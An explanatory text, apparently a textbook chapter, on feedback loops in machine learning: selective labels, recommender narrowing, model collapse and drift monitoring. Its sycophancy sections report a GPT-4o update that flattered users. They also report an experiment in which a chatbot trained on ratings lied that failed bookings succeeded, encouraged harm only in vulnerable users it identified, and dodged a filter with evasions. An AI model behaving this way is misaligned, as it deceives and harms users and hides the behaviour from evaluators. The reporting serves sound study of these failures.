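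Offering the model a bonus for variety worked much better than the other changes. The model earned an extra point for the first person it hired from a group for a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model then segregated less than random choice would have, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, had a much smaller effect. The researchers report that enforcing diversity can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really do differ in their chances of success, perhaps because they have had different schooling.

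### Paying to find out

The variety bonus is a form of exploration, which means sometimes making a decision that looks worse in order to learn from the result. Exploration is also the most direct remedy for selective labels. The lender that refused 2,000 people without a credit history could lend to 200 of them chosen at random. If about 180 repaid, the repayment rate for the whole group would probably be between 86% and 94%, far above the lender's estimate of 60%.

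Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $600. If 90% repay, the 200 loans earn about $6,000, and the lender learns that another 1,800 applicants a year are worth lending to. If the lender was right to be pessimistic and only 60% repay, it loses $36,000 and 80 people have a default on their records. The lender could reduce the cost by starting with small loans. It could also choose mainly applicants close to its cut-off, but it would then learn little about those far below it.

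Exploration is harder to justify when mistakes cause physical harm. A police force could send some patrols to areas chosen at random, which would have broken the deadlock in the urn, but more people would then encounter police for the sake of better data. A hospital can't reasonably silence an alert at random once it knows that the alert saves lives. Before it knows this, it can justify a trial. It can also run the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, which deprives patients of nothing they would otherwise have had, but this measures only how accurate the predictions are, not whether acting on them helps.

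Rules meant to make lending fairer also change which outcomes occur. If a rule requires a lender to approve more people from one group, some of those borrowers will repay and build a credit history, while others will default and find it harder to borrow again. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how a group's average credit score changes after one round of lending under different rules.

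Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, borrowing then raises the score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. Because of its costs, the lender makes money only on the 20 people with a 90% chance.

| People approved | Change in the group's average score |
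|---|---|
| 20 (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 70 | +8.6 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

A rule that raised approvals to 50 would help the group. Raising them to 70 would leave the group worse off than having no rule, though still better off than before the loans, and approving everyone would lower its average score. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to any of these results, depending on the group's scores and on how far the rule moves the lender's cut-off. In their model, a lender that maximises profit does not lower the average score as long as the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is larger than the borrower's. But the score may still improve much less than it could, as it does here.

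The model covers a single round, and the rule might look better over a longer period. The 30 additional borrowers in the second row would give the lender repayment records for people it had never lent to, so the rule would partly serve as exploration. If the lender had underestimated how likely they were to repay, it might continue lending to them after the rule ended. If its estimates had been right, it would lose money on them every year, and the group's gains would last only while the lender was forced to keep lending.

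## User reactions and model outputs that return as training data

A lender can record repayments only on the loans it chose to make. Public-facing systems affect their own training data in two more ways. Developers train on users' reactions, such as what people click, rate or keep watching, and those reactions depend on what the system showed them. Developers also train on text and images from earlier models, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they can't distinguish them from human work. In both cases, a developer's metrics can improve while the system gets worse for some of its users.

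### Shown, clicked, shown more

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products each user sees. Suppose a service shows someone 100 videos a day, half about cooking and half about chess, and she clicks on 12% of the cooking videos and 10% of the chess videos. The loop then works like this:

1. On the first day she clicks on 6 cooking videos and 5 chess videos.
2. The service retrains on her clicks and divides the next day's 100 places in the same ratio, about 55 to 45.
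3. She now sees more cooking videos, so she clicks on about 6.5 of them and 4.5 chess videos. The next ratio is 59 to 41.

Each update multiplies the ratio of cooking to chess by 1.2. After ten updates cooking fills 86% of the places, and after twenty it fills 97%, although her tastes have not changed. The service could avoid this by dividing her clicks on each topic by the number of videos it showed her on that topic, which gives 12% for cooking and 10% for chess every day. Crime records need the same correction for patrols, and the correction has the same weakness here, because once the service stops showing chess, it has no chess clicks to correct.

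Most recommenders also use clicks from similar users. People with unusual tastes resemble few other users, so the system tends to recommend whatever is popular to them. In 2020, Mansoury and colleagues used real film ratings to simulate a loop in which users' reactions to recommendations return as training data. The recommendations increasingly favored popular films and became more alike across users, and these effects were generally stronger for the minority group.

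Users who dislike a service's content may also leave. Suppose a service starts with 500 users from each of two groups and its content suits group B better, so 5% of group A and 2% of group B leave each month. If newcomers replace them in the same proportions as the remaining users, group A makes up only about a quarter of the users after three years. Monthly departures fall from 3.5% to 2.7%, so users appear more satisfied. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar model in which a balanced population settles into a stable but lopsided mix. Baumann notes that the loop then has no initial imbalance to amplify. Checking the first month's data for missing groups would therefore find nothing wrong.

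### How much real services narrow

The choice of recommendation algorithm strongly affects how alike users' purchases become. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares several recommenders on simulated purchases. LightGCN and MultiVAE made users' purchases much more alike, while NeuMF and Item-KNN made them less alike when users followed most of the recommendations.

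Experiments with real users are more informative than simulations, because researchers decide how simulated users react. In a randomised trial on Spotify, which Holtz, Carterette and colleagues reported in 2020, personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by 29%. The recommendations reduced the variety of what each person streamed by about 12%, but increased the variety across all listeners by about 6%, so listeners as a whole did not converge on the same podcasts.

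Several large experiments have found that changing what people are shown online has little effect on their political attitudes. For three months around the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations on a site resembling YouTube. The slant affected what people watched but had limited effects on their opinions.

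These results are consistent with the Spotify trial, because a person can see a narrower range of material without changing their mind. They are good evidence against large, quick effects on opinion, but weaker evidence about feedback loops that run for years or about people with minority tastes, whose losses may hardly affect an average.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers can also train on user ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration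 took about 24 hours.

In post-training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weighting can be enough to tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give a thumbs-up to 50% of honest answers and 90% of flattering ones. If ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If they count equally, flattery wins by 1.5 to 1.3. (The two answers tie when ratings count half as much.)

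The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release it. Those trials used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update's training had also rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

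In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI was candid there about the process, but it called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

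Later measurements suggest that the problem shrank but did not disappear. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. Two months later, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more, so developers who train on ratings still have to counteract this preference. Newer models have since replaced those measured in both reports.

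### Learning which users to mislead

Averages can also hide harm to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings in each round of training.

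In one task, the chatbot tried to book a flight or ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved of answers that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

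The researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, because encouraging everyone would lower the ratings from the other 98%.

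Ordinary testing can easily miss this. A test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including no one from the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also don't include the cues the model had learned to react to. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on those tests as it had before training.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter removed the lies it could detect but left in evasions that still earned good ratings.

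The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots, because the researchers designed the vulnerable users and their largest model had 27 billion parameters. In a study with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval made its answers no more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers as correct more often, by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming. Williams and colleagues suspect that users are easier to exploit than people judging answers for a study, because the model sees information about users. Some users might also give dishonest ratings, a form of data poisoning.

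### How the goblins spread

A rewarded habit can spread through a model's own outputs without user reactions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for sounding playful in an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

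The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. During training, these mentions also increased at almost the same relative rate in answers without that personality. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, a training reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, developers reused some of those outputs as training examples, and the next model became even more likely to mention goblins.

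OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from the reward alone. Mentions of goblins are much easier to search for than flattery or prejudice, and a word search would not find the traits that models have passed on through sequences of numbers.

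### Model collapse in the simplest case

Developers also collect model outputs when they gather training data from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24% of web pages open to crawlers contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. The estimate corrects for errors in AI detectors, but it includes pages that AI only edited, so it is not the share of AI-written text in any training set.

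If each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare cases and variety can disappear. This is called model collapse, and it can happen even when every model is nearly perfect. Suppose a model describes patients' temperatures with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². It produces *n* artificial temperatures, a new model fits a normal distribution to them, and the process repeats.

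The new model estimates the mean as *m*, the average of the *n* values, and the variance as their average squared distance from *m*. If it measured distances from the true mean *μ*, the expected result would be *σ*². But *m* comes from the same values and sits closer to them than *μ* does. The average squared distance from *m* is smaller by exactly (*m* − *μ*)², which has an expected value of *σ*²/*n*. Therefore

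expected new variance = *σ*² − *σ*²/*n* = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)

and after *k* rounds the expected variance is *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)^*k*. With *n* = 100, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. That is an average over many runs, which a few lucky ones pull up. The middle run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. The variance in a single run still shrinks towards zero, because random gains and losses are multiplied together. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting value, although the average change is zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what count, because nobody trains a large language model many times and averages the results.

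The variance collapses slowly when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to *n*, the sample size per round. With a million temperatures per round, 100 rounds would remove about 0.01% of the expected variance.

Rare cases are more likely to disappear from the data. Suppose 5 of 10,000 patient records show a rare disease, and each new model trains on the latest set of records and generates 10,000 artificial ones with the disease at the same average rate. The chance that the disease is missing after one round is 0.7%, but after ten rounds it is about 42%, and once missing it cannot return. If 50 of the original records showed the disease, the chance of losing it within ten rounds would be about 1 in 5,500. Suresh and colleagues find that the time it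 takes to forget a word also grows roughly linearly with the number of times it appeared in the original text.

If retraining on model outputs continues long enough, only one kind of record survives. A group that makes up 5% of the original data has a 95% chance of disappearing and a 5% chance of becoming the only group left. Its average share over many runs stays at 5%, so the average doesn't show that groups disappear in individual runs. The end state is performatively stable, because a model trained on only one kind of record produces only that kind.

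### Replacing data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that. Later models predicted real articles less well and wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

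When each round of retraining included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The experiment also generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which reduces variety even before any retraining.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not throw away their old data. They trained small language models on children's stories, sometimes replacing the stories with the latest model's output and sometimes adding the output to everything collected before. Replacing the data increased the error in every setting they tried. Adding to it kept the error level or reduced it. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

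They explain the difference mathematically for simple linear models. If new data replaces the old data in every round, each round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates, the batch added in round *i* is 1/*i* of the total, so it moves the model 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total added error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's error.

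| Rounds | Replace all data | Replace it with a growing amount of model output | Keep all data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The third column shows that a larger dataset helps but is not enough, because the error keeps growing without the original data. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the original data was kept. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

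### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same graph showed that collapse had been avoided because the error stopped growing.

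By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that keeping real data in training reduces the collapse that can occur when models learn from model output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on model output, and that enough real data reduces it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls continued use of human data the standard remedy and adds that relying on only a few sources of synthetic data makes a model more fragile.

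They still disagree about mixtures. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both this and Gerstgrasser's result can be true. Suppose real text describes 10% of nurses as men and synthetic text describes 20%. A dataset with 0.1% synthetic text would describe 10.01% of nurses as men, however large it grows. Adding more data of the same mix can't remove that error of 0.01 percentage points, but in this example it is far too small to matter. In practice, the size of the remaining error depends on how wrong the synthetic data is.

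Developers now deliberately train models on synthetic data, which software such as *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) helps them generate, and they usually select which examples to keep. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a program generates many candidate questions, picks those that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong labeller answer them. Each new model starts from the same base and trains on all the checked examples so far. This process is very different from training a model on its own unedited output. Leading models also kept improving while AI text spread across the web, so catastrophic model collapse looks unlikely for developers who keep human data and check what they add.

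A developer has less control over text collected from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the main remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has correct labels. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic predictions but still call the loss of rare cases a very real threat, and note that it can harm marginalised groups most. Like an overall error rate, a bound on the average gives a small group little protection.

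### Minority groups and selected outputs

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how such a loop affects gender bias in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. They then retrained it five times on biographies it had generated by continuing the first 30 tokens of the human ones. After each round, the model chose between two professions for real biographies it had not seen. The gap below is the typical difference between how often it chose the right profession for men and for women.

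| Training text | Gap at the start | Highest later gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 points | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Model completions of human openings | 13.2 points | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies by the model | 13.2 points | 18.8 | 13.5 |

When the model completed biographies that humans had begun, the gender gap in recognising nurses grew from 9 points to 43. Male nurses were recognised less often, even though the human openings made up almost half of the text. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap first grew and then shrank. The smaller gap was hardly a recovery, because the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen to the level of guessing.

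The researchers conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear, but their evidence for the timing is weak. They say the model's predictions kept improving, but they measured this on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier to predict. The model's general knowledge score also fell, from 42% to 32% when it was trained on completions, though it fell to 35% with human text too. The contrast in the gender gap is more convincing, since the gap stayed roughly level with human text, but this result comes from one very small model and one set of biographies.

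Selecting which outputs return as training data can speed up the loss of minority text. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are in a minority dialect, and raters keep 50% of the answers in standard English but only 40% of equally good ones in the dialect. Each round multiplies the odds of dialect text by 0.8, so its share falls to 3.5% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. A larger dataset, which slows random losses, would not slow this one. *SynthSentry* cites a proof that retraining on outputs people prefer optimises their preferences when the selection is reliable. If most raters belong to the majority, that proof gives little assurance that the model will serve the minority.

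Selection helps more when it is based on something other than taste. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, whatever dialect the question was in. A developer can also select within groups, for example by keeping the best half of the dialect answers and the best half of the others, which would hold the dialect's share at 10%. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in simulations that feedback loops can make models less fair even when the original data is unbiased. They also found that choosing training batches to represent each group and outcome reduced the unfairness.

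Selecting within groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. It preserves the amount of dialect text but doesn't make that text authentic. It also can't restore examples of a rare disease or a way of speaking that the model no longer produces, because there are none to select. For those, the developer needs the original data or new data from people.

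## Monitoring systems in use and legal duties on data

A chatbot's ratings can rise while it flatters its users, and a hospital model's AUROC can rise while patients die because they didn't get a treatment it advised against. Teams therefore have to choose carefully what to monitor once a system is in use. The choice depends largely on how soon each kind of evidence arrives.

### What arrives at once and what arrives late

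| What to watch | When a team can see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as pulse readings | At once | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Predictions | At once | The same change, since the same inputs give the same predictions |
| Staff reactions, such as dismissed alerts | Minutes to days | Mistakes that staff and model share |
| True outcomes | A day for a move to intensive care, years for a mortgage | Cases in which nobody records the outcome |

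Outcomes are the best evidence, although selective labels and feedback loops can distort them.

Automation can remove the human reports that hospitals could use to check software. In the UK, a human must sign off every chest X-ray report, so a hospital can compare the software's result with the human's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that this check would disappear if software were allowed to report normal X-rays alone. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images the software calls normal. The sample would have to be large. If radiologists read 3,000 of these images and found no missed illness, the hospital could be 95% confident that the software was missing illness in fewer than about one in 1,000 of the images it calls normal.

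### The population stability index

Drift detection means comparing recent data with older data to see whether something has changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). A team divides a feature into ranges, works out what share of people fell into each range during training and what share do now, and adds up over the ranges

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

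Suppose half of a hospital's patients were over 65 when it trained its model, and 70% are now. Then

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose investigating changes above 0.1 and retraining above 0.2, so this one would call for an investigation.

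The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the inputs have changed, not how wrong the model has become. When the heart unit opened, the share of patients with a high pulse rose from 20% to 50%. That change gives a PSI of 0.42, twice the proposed limit for retraining, although the model's risk scores were still correct.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose half of the patients have a raised white-cell count, and 20% of those patients have sepsis. Doctors then adopt a broader definition under which 35% of them do. The patients are the same, so both shares are still 50% and

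PSI = 0 × ln(1) + 0 × ln(1) = 0

The PSI of the model's predictions is also zero. The hospital can discover that the scores are too low only by comparing them with outcomes under the new definition, no matter how often it calculates either figure.

Fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. If a team splits a feature into ten equally common ranges and compares 100 new patients with a very large set of old ones, PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the patient population hasn't changed. With 1,000 new patients, this almost never happens.

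### Running sums

A small, lasting change can be hard to distinguish from week-to-week variation. Suppose an X-ray tool normally marks 10 of every 100 images as abnormal, and a new scanner raises this to 15. A team that checks 100 images a week could set an alarm for any week with 20 or more marked images. Before the change, chance alone would trigger this alarm about once in ten years. After the change, the alarm would still take more than nine weeks on average to go off.

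A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess instead. Each week the team adds the count minus 12.5, which is halfway between the old rate and the rate it wants to detect, and resets the sum to zero if it goes negative. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (new scanner) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images marked abnormal | 9 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
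| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 12 |

No single week comes near 20, but the sum passes the limit in the fourth week of using the new scanner. On average, this chart detects the change in about five weeks, with roughly the same rate of false alarms as the simpler rule. Raising the limit would make false alarms rarer and detection slower.

A hospital whose patients get older will see more abnormal X-rays even if the software has no fault. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by estimating the probability *p* that the tool will report the finding on each image, given facts such as the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + *p*)) when the tool reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + *p*) when it does not. A report that had a 10% probability adds 0.60, while one that had a 50% probability adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

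### Two X-ray products at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of monitoring on two commercial chest X-ray products. They ran 898 old images at one NHS trust and 564 at another through both products, inside the hospitals' own networks, and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. An image took 20 seconds on average to appear on the dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

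The system compared each image's features with those of the rest and flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual. About 90% of these had a problem with image quality, most often a badly positioned patient. The system is therefore a useful quality check, but the 78 flags are weak evidence of drift. The researchers set the limit for flagging slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so the system would flag just under a tenth of them whether or not anything had changed.

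The running sums stayed within their limits for most findings. They signalled that one product had begun to report one finding too often and two others too rarely, and that the second product reported one finding too often. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Each finding had two charts, one for each direction of change, so if each of the two products had reported 20 findings, there would have been 80 charts and four expected false alarms.

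Four staff at each trust also accepted or rejected the software's reports in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust, but the fitted agreement rate at the second rose from about 70% to 83%. The staff there may have become too trusting or learned that the software was usually right. The study had no true diagnoses for comparison, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

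For the same reason, the trial gives no figure for how long a real fault would go unnoticed or how many faults the monitoring would miss. Luis and colleagues did not plant any known faults either. They did find a fault in the monitoring platform itself, which deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second trust's records. The results for images and predictions therefore come from one trust only. With the same 30-day limit, a hospital investigating a patient's death two months later would also find the raw data gone.

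In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on a known change, using chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged. They concluded that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to notice that its inputs have changed, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images and on which patients they show.

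### A failure in one patient group

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, that failures often affect a small part of the data and do not show up in overall figures. Suppose a hospital's alert misses 20% of deteriorating patients in every group, then begins to miss 40% in a group that makes up 5% of those patients. The overall miss rate rises from 20% to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with an ordinary significance test, the hospital needs outcomes for about 12,700 deteriorating patients. If it tests the group separately, it needs outcomes for about 36 of the group's patients, who will turn up among roughly 720 deteriorating patients overall.

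Testing each group separately increases the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that monitors 24 combinations of ethnicity, sex and age, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 71% chance of at least one in every round if the tests are independent. Staff who investigate too many false alarms will stop looking. A sensible compromise is to choose in advance a few groups that the model had little data on or that its errors would hurt most, and to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm for the rest.

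### Repair, wait or retrain

An alarm alone is little help in deciding what to do next. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the shop should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the shop should retrain the model. If a change in the logging software has corrupted the data, the shop should repair the software. The drop looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check the error logs and the marketing calendar to tell them apart.

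Retraining on corrupted data can make a fault permanent. In every 1,000 patients, the simple alert that goes off for every high pulse catches 80 who deteriorate and misses 40. A software update then records 100 of the 200 high pulses as normal, and the alert catches only 40. The PSI for pulse is only 0.08, too low to prompt an investigation under the proposed limits. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model assigns patients with a "normal" pulse a risk of 8.9%, which is correct for the faulty records. Its calibration looks excellent, but it cannot identify the 40 patients the alert stopped catching after the update.

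Retraining carries other risks. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new cases gets worse at those it learned earlier, such as rare tumours. The newest data may also contain planted examples, or lack bad outcomes that the previous version of the model helped to prevent. Instead of retraining, a team can recalibrate the model's scores, go back to an earlier version or switch the system off while it investigates.

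Al-Horani and Tadesse propose that a person review the model if AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope is off by more than 20%. They have not tested these limits, but Kopanitsa's four hospital systems allow a rough check. None of the four would have crossed either limit in its first six months, although the slopes of the deterioration and sepsis models had already fallen by about 13%. Three would later have crossed at least one limit. The deterioration model would have crossed only the calibration limit, since its AUROC fell by 4.9%. Limits like these would catch large declines in models of this kind, but only after months of overconfident scores.

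### Checking fairness when nobody recorded the groups

Testing by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't have this information. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages. Training a model to prioritise the cases it handles worst doesn't require this information, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) caution in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that those cases may not belong to any disadvantaged community.

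The usual alternative is to guess. A method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live:

probability of group *r* ∝ P(*r* | surname) × P(area | *r*)

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are Black and 30% are white. Someone with that surname lives in an area where one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents live. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives relative weights of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for Black and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for white. The estimated chance that this person is Black is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.2), or 37%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would count the person as white.

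US regulators used such guesses about race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how the guesses affect audit results. North Carolina's voter register records the race that people report, so the researchers could compare it with a guess based on first name, surname and address for 1.85 million voters. They then matched each voter with the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area.

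The guesses were moderately accurate. About 74% of the voters labelled Black had reported being Black, but 32% of all Black voters were labelled white. Errors like these mix the two groups. If 74% of people labelled Black and 11% of people labelled white are Black, and everyone else is white, the measured gap is 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63, or 63%, of the true gap.

The table gives the gap in monthly premiums between each group and white voters. The middle column isolates the effect of blending by giving every voter the average premium of their true group.

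| Group | Self-reported race | Blending alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Blending alone would shrink every gap, but the gap for Black voters came out 29% too large because the errors are not random. Both the guessed race and the premium depend partly on address. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white, and vice versa, so the guessed groups differ more by neighbourhood than the real ones do. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race.

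The premiums in this study are averages for whole postal areas, so location plays an unusually large role. In an audit of decisions that have little to do with address, blending might have the larger effect and hide a real gap. An auditor who has only guesses can't easily tell whether they overstate or understate the gap, so a result based on them is a reason to investigate further but poor proof of discrimination or its absence.

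Organisations sometimes have better options than guessing which group each person belongs to. They can ask a sample of volunteers, though the people who answer may not be typical. A trusted third party can hold the group data and return only the comparison, which Xin and colleagues regard as often more reliable than guessing. Organisations can also report a range of possible values. If 60% of applicants in an area belong to group B and a lender approves half of all applicants there, it must approve between 17% and 83% of group B. This range is wide, but the figures can't support a narrower one. Combining data from many areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group would narrow it.

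### What a datasheet records

Someone checking a model also needs to know where its data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document answering standard questions about why it was created, whom it covers, how its examples were chosen and labelled, what is missing, and which uses to avoid. For the hospital's alert, a datasheet would define the label as "moved to intensive care within a day" and ideally note that patients who died on the ward count as negatives.

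Developers often leave such documents incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Documentation matters most for popular datasets, but even a filled-in section can be vague or wrong.

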